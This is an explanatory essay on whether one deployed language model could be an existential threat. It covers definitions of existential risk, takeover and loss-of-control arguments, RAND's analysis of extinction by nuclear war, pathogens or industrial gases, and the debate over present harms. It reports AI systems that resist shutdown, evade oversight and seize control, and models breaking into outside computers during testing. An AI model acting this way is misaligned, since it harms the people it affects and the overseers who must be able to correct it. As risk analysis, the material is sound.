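# Can a Deployed Language Model Be an Existential Threat? The Criteria, the Burden of Proof and Who Decides

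## What the question asks, and how it arose

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that responds to text with text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and many millions of people use them. Since 2023, some researchers, campaigners and company staff have warned that this technology could lead to human extinction. Others call the warning science fiction, marketing or a distraction from harms people already suffer. Both sides mostly argue about AI in general. A narrower question is whether one particular model, already released and in daily use, is an existential threat, meaning that it could lead to a catastrophe of that size by a realistic path, with a probability too large to ignore.

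### Existential risk and the disasters people survive

Most later writers start from the definition that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they reach and by whether the victims can recover. A car theft and a fatal crash are both personal, but only the crash is terminal. Recessions and genocides affect larger groups, and of these only genocide is terminal. Bostrom kept the word "existential" for dangers that are both global and terminal, those whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

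Readers easily miss the second half of that definition. Extinction is the plainest case, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe as extinction alone. Humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, so the concern has to be early extinction. And some futures in which people survive could be about as bad, and she gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to keep permanent control of the whole world. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, groups the possibilities by what humanity gets locked into, which might be a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or a world with civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form. His definition of an existential catastrophe, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential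 risks just about humanity*, is shorter than Bostrom's: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. It killed tens of millions of people, but humanity recovered, and the deaths scarcely show on the chart of world population in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013). An all-out nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe if, as in one of Greaves's cases, it left a small number of people living at subsistence and no advanced civilisation ever rose again. The difference between the two kinds of catastrophe is larger than the number of dead suggests. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek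 Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the final one percent would also end all later history.

Bostrom is explicit that a survivable disaster need not be minor or acceptable. He counts a decade of Nazi-style rule over the world as survivable. The distinction matters when a language model is accused of being an existential threat. If a model helped someone shut down a country's power grid, that would be dreadful, but it would not show that the model was an existential threat.

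Scholars disagree about some marginal cases of who counts as humanity. Bostrom and Ord both include any descendants or successors humans may give rise to. Greaves allows that replacement by other beings, including artificial ones, need not be a catastrophe if they share the intelligence and sentience that make human lives matter. People in the public dispute over language models use "extinction" to mean that everyone dies, and hardly any of them have such a benign replacement in mind.

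Whether something counts as a risk also depends on what people know. Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, some people worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened. Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because the outcome had some probability given what was known at the time, and people can only base decisions on what they know. On this view, an existing device can pose an existential risk partly because nobody understands it well enough, and can stop posing one when somebody shows by calculation that the disaster can't happen. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether anyone can do an equivalent calculation for them.

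### What a deployed model consists of

The core of a language model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts text well, and further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. When training stops, the weights stay the same unless the developer changes them. They do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable computers and feeds them text.

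The developer builds a product around the weights. It usually includes a chat window or a connection for other companies' software, standing instructions the user may never see, filters that screen requests and answers, and limits on who may use the service and how much. Two products with the same weights can behave quite differently if one has strict filters and the other has few.

A model that can only chat affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Developers and customers now connect many models to web browsers, programs that run code, mailboxes and company servers, and grant them permissions along with these tools. People call a model an agent when it uses such tools to work through a long task, choosing each step itself. A model that poses little danger in a homework app may pose much more if it has an administrator's password and works unsupervised for a day.

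A popular model runs as thousands of copies at once, all with the same weights, so a weakness in the weights is present in every copy. Each copy works on its own conversation or task, usually without any memory of the others, but the copies can divide up work if their tools let them exchange messages.

A deployed model is a trained model that is available to people outside the team that trained it, together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. A claim about its danger has to be about that whole combination. People who argue over whether "the model" is dangerous sometimes disagree only about which combination they mean.

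How the public gets access also matters. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, and users only send text and get text back. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten a filter overnight, close an account or withdraw the model. Withdrawal stops further use only if nobody has stolen the weights, and it does not undo what users or agents have already done with the model. With open weights, the developer publishes them for download. Anyone with adequate hardware can then run the model privately, connect it to any tools they like and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Researchers benefit greatly because they can examine the model directly without asking permission. But no one can recall the copies, so a developer who discovers a danger after an open release can do little more than warn people.

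Outsiders learn about a model's dangers largely from evaluations and system cards. An evaluation is a structured test. It may measure what a model can do when testers push it, such as breaking into a mock computer network, what it tends to do when left alone with a task, or how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. A system card is a document, usually published when the model is released, in which the developer reports the results of such tests and gives its own judgement of the risk. The developer has usually done much of the testing itself.

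### From imagined machines to named products

For most of its history, the fear that AI would cause human extinction concerned machines that did not yet exist. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* traces the fear to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and to Norbert Wiener, who warned less than a decade later that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. In 2002 Bostrom included a "badly programmed superintelligence" in a list of ways humanity might come to a sudden end. He placed it fourth in rough order of likelihood, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that our world is a simulation that somebody switches off. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the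 solar system into a calculator to do so, killing the person who asked.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete weights in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then the press had made GPT-2 famous as the program too dangerous to release. OpenAI's stated worry was that people would abuse the model, a harm far short of extinction. Still, the episode set a pattern in which a developer treats a particular model as a possible hazard and assesses that hazard before deciding whether to release it. It also shows how final an open release is, since anyone can still download GPT-2.

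In 2023, the debate about real AI products began to include the risk of human extinction. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, a few months after ChatGPT had made language models widely known. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) notes that the letter listed "loss of control of our civilization" among the possible harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of AI, went further, arguing that any system more advanced than GPT-4 posed an unacceptable risk of takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and humans cannot take it back. The subject also came up at a White House press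 conference. Baum remarks that language models were arguably the first real, rather than hypothetical, systems to raise this concern.

The letter used GPT-4 as the threshold and placed the danger in systems more powerful than it. Neither the signatories' demand nor Yudkowsky's position amounts to a claim that GPT-4 itself could end humanity.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to The Korea Times, more than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The statement mentions no model or date. It is so general that people with very different fears could sign it, and it cannot settle an argument about any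 one system.

Critics replied at once with two main complaints that have persisted. They said that talk of takeover draws attention away from existing harms, such as misinformation and biased output, and that it helps sell the product by making it look more powerful than it is. Baum thinks the second complaint is plausible, but that selling a product this way would be out of character for companies, which have a long record of playing risks down.

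The warnings grew sharper and more personal in September 2026. That July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that some of their models had broken into outside organisations' computers during testing. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that those who develop the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*. Evan Hubinger, who tests whether Anthropic's safety methods hold up, said publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic research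 on how people can supervise very capable systems, added that it "could happen in the next few years", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*.

Some listeners suspected the warnings were publicity, because both companies were expected to sell shares to the public soon. Coxon could answer that suspicion in his own case, because he had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his stock vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. The post drew more than 125 million views.

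Far fewer people will have seen what Coxon and Hubinger said about the models then in use. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He said current models might hack into something and damage infrastructure but were not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was "low" and that he was worried about superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, arising once AI systems begin to improve themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the best-known voices on the danger, made the same distinction in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. He said fears of extinction do not concern current systems, and he thinks human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two.

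Most of the famous warnings are about models that do not exist yet, so they cannot simply be applied to one that does. Anyone who quotes Hubinger's 10 percent as a verdict on the current Claude misquotes him. But the warnings do not show that existing models are safe either. An existing model may pose a low risk rather than none, and even a low risk may be too high when everyone's life is at stake. The models in the warnings may also be much closer now. In 2002 Bostrom was writing about a machine that nobody knew how to build, whereas Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that matters could be out of control by the end of 2027. If he is anywhere near right, the warnings are about the next release or the one after, and somebody will have to judge that model as an existing one on the day it becomes available.

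The claim that a particular existing model is an existential threat therefore needs its own argument, for or against. Making it requires settling what the claim means for a single named system, what evidence would prove or refute it, and who decides.

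## What would have to be true of one model

Anyone who says that a model M is an existential threat is claiming that there is a realistic path, with more than a negligible probability, from M as people can use it now to an existential catastrophe. For such a path to exist, M has to meet all five of the following conditions.

1. M has enough capability to cause such a catastrophe or to help people cause it.
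2. M, or somebody using it, turns that capability to a catastrophic end.
3. M has the access it needs, whether to computers, laboratories, weapons or willing people.
4. The defences against it fail.
5. Humanity cannot recover from the damage.

A sceptic can refute a path by refuting any one of its conditions. If there are several paths, the sceptic has to do this for each of them, because the accuser needs only one that holds.

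### The conditions and the objections to them

On capability, sceptics complain that nobody can say what M would do. Coxon, whose resignation drew so much attention in September 2026, partly agrees. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he wrote, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. In the same article Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water". People who take the danger seriously often reply that a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. That is a fair point about a machine far cleverer than any human, but a poor one about M, because M exists and people can test it. An accuser should at least be able to name the abilities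 that make M dangerous. Baum, for example, compares language models with seven characteristics of an AI that could take over.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that experts fear two broad paths: people could weaponise a very powerful AI or lose control of it. Both look doubtful at first, because hardly anyone wants to kill everyone and it is not clear that a language model wants anything. The usual answer to the doubt about lost control is instrumental convergence, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises. Many different goals require the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching the system off. A machine could therefore do terrible harm without any ill will, as Bostrom's giant calculator does. But the calculator pursues one goal without limit, and somebody would have to show that M does too.

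M may have millions of users, and a handful with terrible aims would be enough. They might also cause a larger disaster than they intended. According to Gulf News, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for Claude's help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic said such research could also lead to better vaccines, so the request does not prove that anyone meant harm.

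A model's access to dangerous systems can grow long after its release, with no change to its weights, so a finding that M lacks such access should state when it was made. Researchers at RAND, an American institute that studies national security, concluded in 2025 that "at present" AI could not cause nuclear weapons to be used, because the command systems have strict safeguards. According to Gulf News, they added that this could change if armed forces build AI models into the chain of decisions, or if a model breaks into those systems. A RAND paper on robots raises the possibility that millions of them will be one software update away from serving as bodies for AI-enabled adversaries, though RAND expects the robots' benefits to outweigh the risks in most contexts.

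The sceptic has a stronger argument about defences. M would have to get past its developer's filters and monitoring, and then past police forces, armies, public health services and many other AI systems, some of them as capable as M and working for the defenders. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that most safeguards depend on a bottleneck that can fail, such as a human supervisor who may not notice a problem or an off switch that may not work. The defences may also fail together, because a trick that gets round one copy's safeguards may well work on all the others. An open release also removes the developer's own defences.

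An existential loss must be permanent, which rules out most of the harm that people expect from AI in the near future. According to Gulf News, Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within months, at a cost of perhaps billions of dollars. That would be a disaster, but people would rebuild, as they have after every war and plague so far. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to note an exception. A loss can also be permanent without killing many people, as in Greaves's example of the oppressive world regime.

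### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 study examined the capability and permanence conditions in their most extreme form. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes working on it with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed, by nuclear war, by disease or by changing the climate. They analyzed scenarios and did not experiment on any actual model.

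Vermeer's team thinks some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. The fires would send less ash into the atmosphere than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population. But the team judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to reach another way.

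To cause human extinction through global warming, an AI would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases without international monitors finding out. These gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. That amount, which is less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave humans nowhere to live. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people would move, if necessary to the poles.

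Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, but he does not call extinction impossible. The team found that an AI's attempt would fail unless it had four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support once society began to collapse. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The ability to carry on without people seems the hardest for a deployed language model to acquire, because the model runs in data centres that people power and repair.

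Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* raises the good objection that killing would be easy for an AI with lasting control. It could order one part of the population to kill another, and it would have billions of years to finish. This shifts the argument from killing to control, which is probably the right focus. But the objection assumes the AI already has control, and M's accuser would have to show how M could gain it.

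RAND also tested for extinction, which is a stricter standard than existential catastrophe. Greaves's case of a nuclear war whose few survivors never rebuild would be an existential catastrophe, although it is not an extinction. Vermeer's reassuring result about nuclear weapons therefore doesn't rule out a catastrophe of that kind.

### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose someone assigns a probability to each of the five conditions for M. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

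| Condition | Estimated separately | Estimated for a highly capable M |
|---|---|---|
| Enough capability | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Catastrophic end | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Access | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defences fail | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No recovery | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All five together | 0.00005 | 0.00125 |

The left-hand column gives the estimated probability of each condition in general, and multiplying these estimates gives 5 in 100,000. That method is correct only if the conditions are independent, so that learning that one holds would not change the estimate of any other. These conditions are surely not independent, because a model with enough skill to end civilisation would probably also be good at deceiving the people who watch it and at obstructing any recovery. If high capability raises the last two probabilities to 0.5 each, the product is 1.25 in 1,000, which is twenty-five times higher.

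Both columns can come from the same honest beliefs. Suppose defences fail half the time against a highly capable model and about 5.6 percent of the time against any other. If there is a 0.1 chance that M is highly capable, they fail 10 percent of the time overall. An estimate of 0.1 for defences failing is therefore right on average, but the figure should be 0.5 in the only case that can end in catastrophe. The correct figure for each condition is its probability given that all the earlier ones hold.

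Dependence can also lower the total. A developer that sees great capability in M may restrict who can use it. If that cut the access figure from 0.5 to 0.1, the right-hand product would fall to 2.5 in 10,000. Dividing a path into more steps can also mislead, because forecasters seldom put any step close to 1, so a longer list yields a smaller product without any new evidence.

Even the lowest of these figures is not obviously negligible. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5 in 100,000 chance of extinction amounts to about 400,000 expected deaths.

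Cappelen and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities for AI as a whole. They start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They define "extremely powerful" as capable enough to threaten human survival. They count extinction as destruction, along with a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of people's power to make meaningful choices.

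The premise about power fails if scientific barriers stop progress or humanity bans the research. The paper expresses doubt that scientific barriers will be enough, because AI systems can help improve AI and because millions of roughly human-level systems could be dangerous without any superintelligence. It also expresses doubt about a ban, because developers are in a race, though a frightening accident might bring one about.

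The premise about destruction fails if the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy people, or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have such a reason. The paper calls the first case alignment and the second oversight. Alignment in this sense is a weak requirement, since an AI that was merely indifferent to humanity would meet it. But even an indifferent AI might compete with people for resources or resist their control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks add up. A steady risk of one in a thousand per year comes to about 63 percent over a thousand years.

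Cappelen and colleagues compare these four chances of survival to coin tosses. Humanity tosses the next coin only if the last one came up tails, and is destroyed only if all four come up tails. If each chance of survival is 50 percent once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25 percent. If each is 10 percent, the probability of destruction is about 66 percent, and if each is 90 percent, it is 1 in 10,000. A ninefold disagreement about each toss thus becomes a more than 6,500-fold disagreement about the probability of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues think the 90 percent estimates are unreasonable and argue that the probability of destruction is at least 5 percent.

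None of this gives a figure for M, because the premises are forecasts about a few thousand years and M already exists. For M, the question about scientific barriers becomes a factual one about whether this model is powerful enough. A ban on research would come too late, though the developer could still withdraw the model. The point about small risks adding up is much weaker for M, since developers usually replace a hosted model within a year or two. It still applies to open weights, which stay in circulation, and to the whole succession of models.

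### Direct threats, risk factors and precursors

People who call M an existential threat mean different things. Some mean that M is a direct threat, able to cause the catastrophe itself. Others mean that M is a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely but can't cause one alone. Still others mean that M is a precursor, a step towards a later model that could cause one.

The five conditions apply only to the charge that a model is a direct threat. The other two charges need different evidence and different remedies. Withdrawing a hosted model early enough could end a direct threat, but it would do little about a precursor whose makers have already learned what they needed from it.

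A harmless model can be a precursor to a dangerous one. Revenue from M may fund its successor, M may write some of the successor's code, or M may show that a method works. Cappelen and colleagues add that when a system turns out to be safe, researchers are tempted to build a more powerful one. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster alarms people, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Calling M a precursor is therefore mostly an objection to what people do next, and someone can accept it while thinking M itself is perfectly safe.

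Kasirzadeh provides much of the theory behind the charge that M is a risk factor. She distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and large-scale. It has one source, which most writers imagine as a superintelligent system, and it accelerates unchecked and reaches every part of society. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions from many sources affect particular parts of society. Over the years they weaken society and its ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

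Her illustration is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already left society fragile when an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, years of disinformation make cooperation difficult, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the effects of COVID-19 showed. But the world recovered from COVID-19, and while she explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, she does not explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

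*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) does more to explain why the damage might last. In this model, AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms interact so that their combined effect is much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the result causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality stirs up unrest, repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, rich people buy protection and lose interest in the problem, and disinformation keeps everyone else from agreeing on what the problem is.

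Such a society could then become unable to recover. People who gained power through AI might use it to stay in power indefinitely. Or competition might push governments and companies to hand over one decision after another to AI systems, until no human was in charge and no group could step back without falling behind the others. A weakened society would also be easier for an AI to take over, because the AI would need less capability and people would be slower to notice and resist. An accumulative path can therefore end in a decisive event, and M could raise the risk of a takeover by a different model.

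Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves aside ways AI might help, such as by strengthening cyber defence, so his argument doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. He also doesn't claim that any existing system poses this threat. In early 2025, he noted that most people doubted AI could yet cause a catastrophe on this scale.

### When M is one cause among several

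If M meets all five conditions, it remains a threat even after a rival offers an equally capable model on the same terms. Each developer could then say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing. If that were enough to clear a model, neither would be a threat, which is absurd when either could end humanity.

Whether M is an existential threat depends on what M could lead to. The value of withdrawing it is a separate question, because that also depends on what else people can get. It varies with the path to catastrophe, too. Somebody planning an attack would switch to the rival's model, so removing M would achieve little. But if the worry is that a model escapes human control, two models give two chances for it to happen, and removing one might nearly halve the risk. Cappelen and colleagues describe the resulting trap, in which each developer stands to gain a great deal, everyone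 bears the risk, and if one developer stops, its rivals carry on. That is a good argument for a rule that binds all developers, but it doesn't show that M is safe.

A thousand modest models from many makers might run markets, power grids and news feeds, and their failures together might cause a collapse that none could have caused alone. Kasirzadeh allows for this, writing that no single AI application need pose an immediate existential threat. The threat is then the whole collection, and each model is a risk factor. If 900 of them would have been enough, no single one was necessary, but that does not make each one harmless, just as a coal plant is not harmless because the world would warm without it. A thousand copies of M, however, are all the same model, so what they do together counts as M's doing. Products that look separate may also run on the same model, so anyone counting models has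 to check.

Finally, people may supply what M lacks. M might be excellent at writing attack software or designing molecules but unable to carry out a plan that takes months. A government or an armed group could choose the target, divide the work, hide it and decide when to act. In the bioweapon scenario in RAND's study, as Gulf News describes it, humans oversee and carry out the attack. Showing that M lacks one of Vermeer's four requirements therefore does not rule it out as a threat, because its users may supply the objective, the access and the plan.

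Whether M counts as a threat also depends on how much it contributed. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist organisation that is already very powerful and gets a little extra help from a weak AI. They suggest that one could then say something other than AI destroyed humanity. At the other extreme, M does nearly all of the difficult work and its users only choose the target. Most realistic cases fall in between, and the best way to judge them is to compare the users' chance of success with M to their chance with textbooks, search engines and older models. To use invented numbers again, M would be a minor contributor if it raised their chance from one in a million to two in a million. If it raised their chance to one in a hundred, it would be reasonable to call M a direct threat, regardless of who did the planning.

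## Hypothetical risk and present risk

Sceptics often dismiss the danger from a language model as hypothetical, and people who fear it answer that the danger is already here. The two sides frequently misunderstand each other because "hypothetical" can mean four different things when applied to a risk.

1. The harm has not happened. A wartime bomb under a building site has killed nobody so far, but it is complete and could go off this afternoon.
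2. The thing that would do the harm does not exist. In 1935 nobody had built an atomic bomb.
3. The thing exists, but the conditions for harm do not yet hold. A deadly virus in a laboratory freezer infects nobody unless someone takes it out or the containment fails.
4. People conjecture the harm without evidence. Someone might announce that an asteroid nobody has found will hit the Earth in 2060.

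A risk can be hypothetical in one of these ways and not in another. In 1939 there was no atomic bomb, but physicists had good reason to think that somebody could build one. Evidence can also be good in general but missing in a particular case, as with the asteroid. Astronomers can infer from known asteroids that others remain undiscovered, which is a reason to keep searching the sky but not to believe a forecast about a particular asteroid in 2060. Likewise, evidence that AI in general may be dangerous is a reason to test a particular model, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

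When Coxon and Hubinger issued their warnings in September 2026, the version of Claude that the public was using had not caused an existential catastrophe. The harm was hypothetical in that sense, but Claude itself existed, unlike the superintelligence that the warnings were mostly about.

Even Coxon thought the conditions for harm did not hold, though this was a matter of judgement. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to MIT Technology Review saw no realistic way for AI with current capabilities to kill everyone, though another was more cautious.

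Incidents that year had shown that some models could break into outside computers, but this fell far short of showing a path to extinction. In an AFP article carried by Prothom Alo, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". He objected to conjecture without evidence but still wanted governments to regulate AI.

People often respond to warnings about a model by saying that no one has died. If true, this shows that the harm has not happened, but it leaves open whether the model exists, whether the conditions for harm hold and how good the evidence is. An unexploded bomb under a building site has not killed anyone either, and its fuse may still work. The same reasoning would dismiss any risk whose harm has not happened yet.

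### How a risk becomes present after release

A risk is present when the thing that could do the harm exists and the conditions for harm are met, so the harm could begin now. A model can start to pose a present risk long after its developer finishes training it.

New tools and permissions are the quickest way to extend what a deployed model can do. According to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, GPT-4 could not act on its own when OpenAI released it, but people quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and operate software, including other AI models. Better ways of using a model can also bring out more of its abilities. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that developers can "unhobble" a model, for instance by having it reason step by step or by building it into a larger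 system.

Other people may also train the model further, to teach it a speciality or to stop it refusing requests. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from drug research in which an AI system meant to design medicines was easily repurposed. It then generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. The system was not a language model and produced only designs, but its makers had not set out to build anything dangerous.

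Wider use raises the risk even if nobody changes the model. Suppose that one user in ten million would like to commit mass murder. A model with a million users has roughly a 10 percent chance of having at least one such user, while a model with 200 million users would average twenty. More businesses and public services also come to depend on a popular model, so a single flaw can do more damage.

Publishing the weights, or losing them to a thief, permanently removes the developer's filters and monitoring. Conditions outside the model can also change. Swoboda and colleagues mention that gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, is becoming cheaper and easier to obtain. If a model can already help somebody design a pathogen, cheaper DNA could make that help usable without any change to the model.

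Tools and permissions mostly change what a model can reach, and further training can bring out or sharpen skills, but neither is likely to turn a modest model into one that can outwit everyone. These routes matter most for a model that is already close to that level. A sceptic who thinks a model falls far short of it can accept every one of these routes and still think the existential risk from that model is negligible.

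### What Russell meant

In September 2026, Stuart Russell said that existential fears do not concern current AI systems. This is probably the most useful quotation a defender of today's models could have, because Russell is among the most prominent people warning of extinction. The wording is AFP's paraphrase, but the rest of the interview makes his meaning fairly clear. He described an out-of-control future AI that might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or might persuade people to start a nuclear war, perhaps after hacking into early-warning systems. He compared humans facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees trying to work out how humans could wipe them out.

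Russell therefore meant that the system that would do the harm does not exist. One could also read him as saying that the conditions for current models to do harm do not yet hold, but the condition he thinks is missing is intelligence well beyond our own, and a model that had it would be a different model from the current ones.

Russell did not mean that the fear lacks evidence. In February he had told a meeting in New Delhi that training language models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports his estimate that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most mental work, was one to four years away.

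Russell also thought people could misuse AI in the meantime, and his example, an AI-enabled terror attack, would not require superintelligence. So it is fair to quote him against the charge that a model of September 2026 was an existential threat, but not as saying that such a model was safe or that its successor would be.

Judgements about present risk can quickly become outdated. In July 2025, a Brookings article called the prospect of general intelligence remote, citing among its reasons the modest improvement of GPT-4.5 and the failings of "today's glitchy AI agents". Developers have since replaced those models, so a reader in 2026 who wants to know whether the dangerous system now exists has to look at the newer ones.

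### The dispute over distraction

Many critics object less to the claim that AI could end humanity than to the attention and money it diverts from present harms. This argument about priorities does not settle whether any model is dangerous, since even a true warning can distract people from other problems.

The best-known early objection to focusing on hypothetical risk came three days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, replied in a statement that Gebru's research institute published (DAIR, 2023). They wrote that the letter steered discussion to the "hypothetical risks" of imagined digital minds and ignored actual harms, including worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They said the people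 who should have a say included artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering AI output.

Gebru and her colleagues also argued that talk of powerful minds shifts responsibility, because people who speak of an AI that might decide to harm them may forget the company that built and sold it. They called for regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and holds them responsible for what their products do. Mitchell objected on moral grounds in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

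In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* brought the complaint to a much larger audience. The editors called for "serious discussion about actual risks" in place of "fearmongering narratives" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). According to Swoboda and colleagues, they had two main reasons. They thought stories of doom encourage countries to race each other, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought such stories let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

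The critics' claims about present harms are well supported. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes how Dutch tax authorities, relying on risk profiles made with AI systems, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Writing in *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. Investigators can identify the victims of these harms and find out what went wrong, so a government cannot use uncertainty as a reason to ignore them. Many of the harms come from systems other than language models, so not all of them are evidence against ChatGPT or Claude.

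A speculative danger can also become an excuse for neglecting present problems, even when nobody is lying about the danger. A company that talks about the extinction risk of its future products can look responsible while doing little about the faults of the ones it sells now, and a minister can hold a summit on superintelligence instead of fixing a benefits system. Swoboda and colleagues find both suspicions in the work of the philosopher David Thorstad.

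The usual reply is that attention to extinction risk need not take attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, break the critics' argument into steps and look for evidence of each. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, which they think ChatGPT explains more simply. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks.

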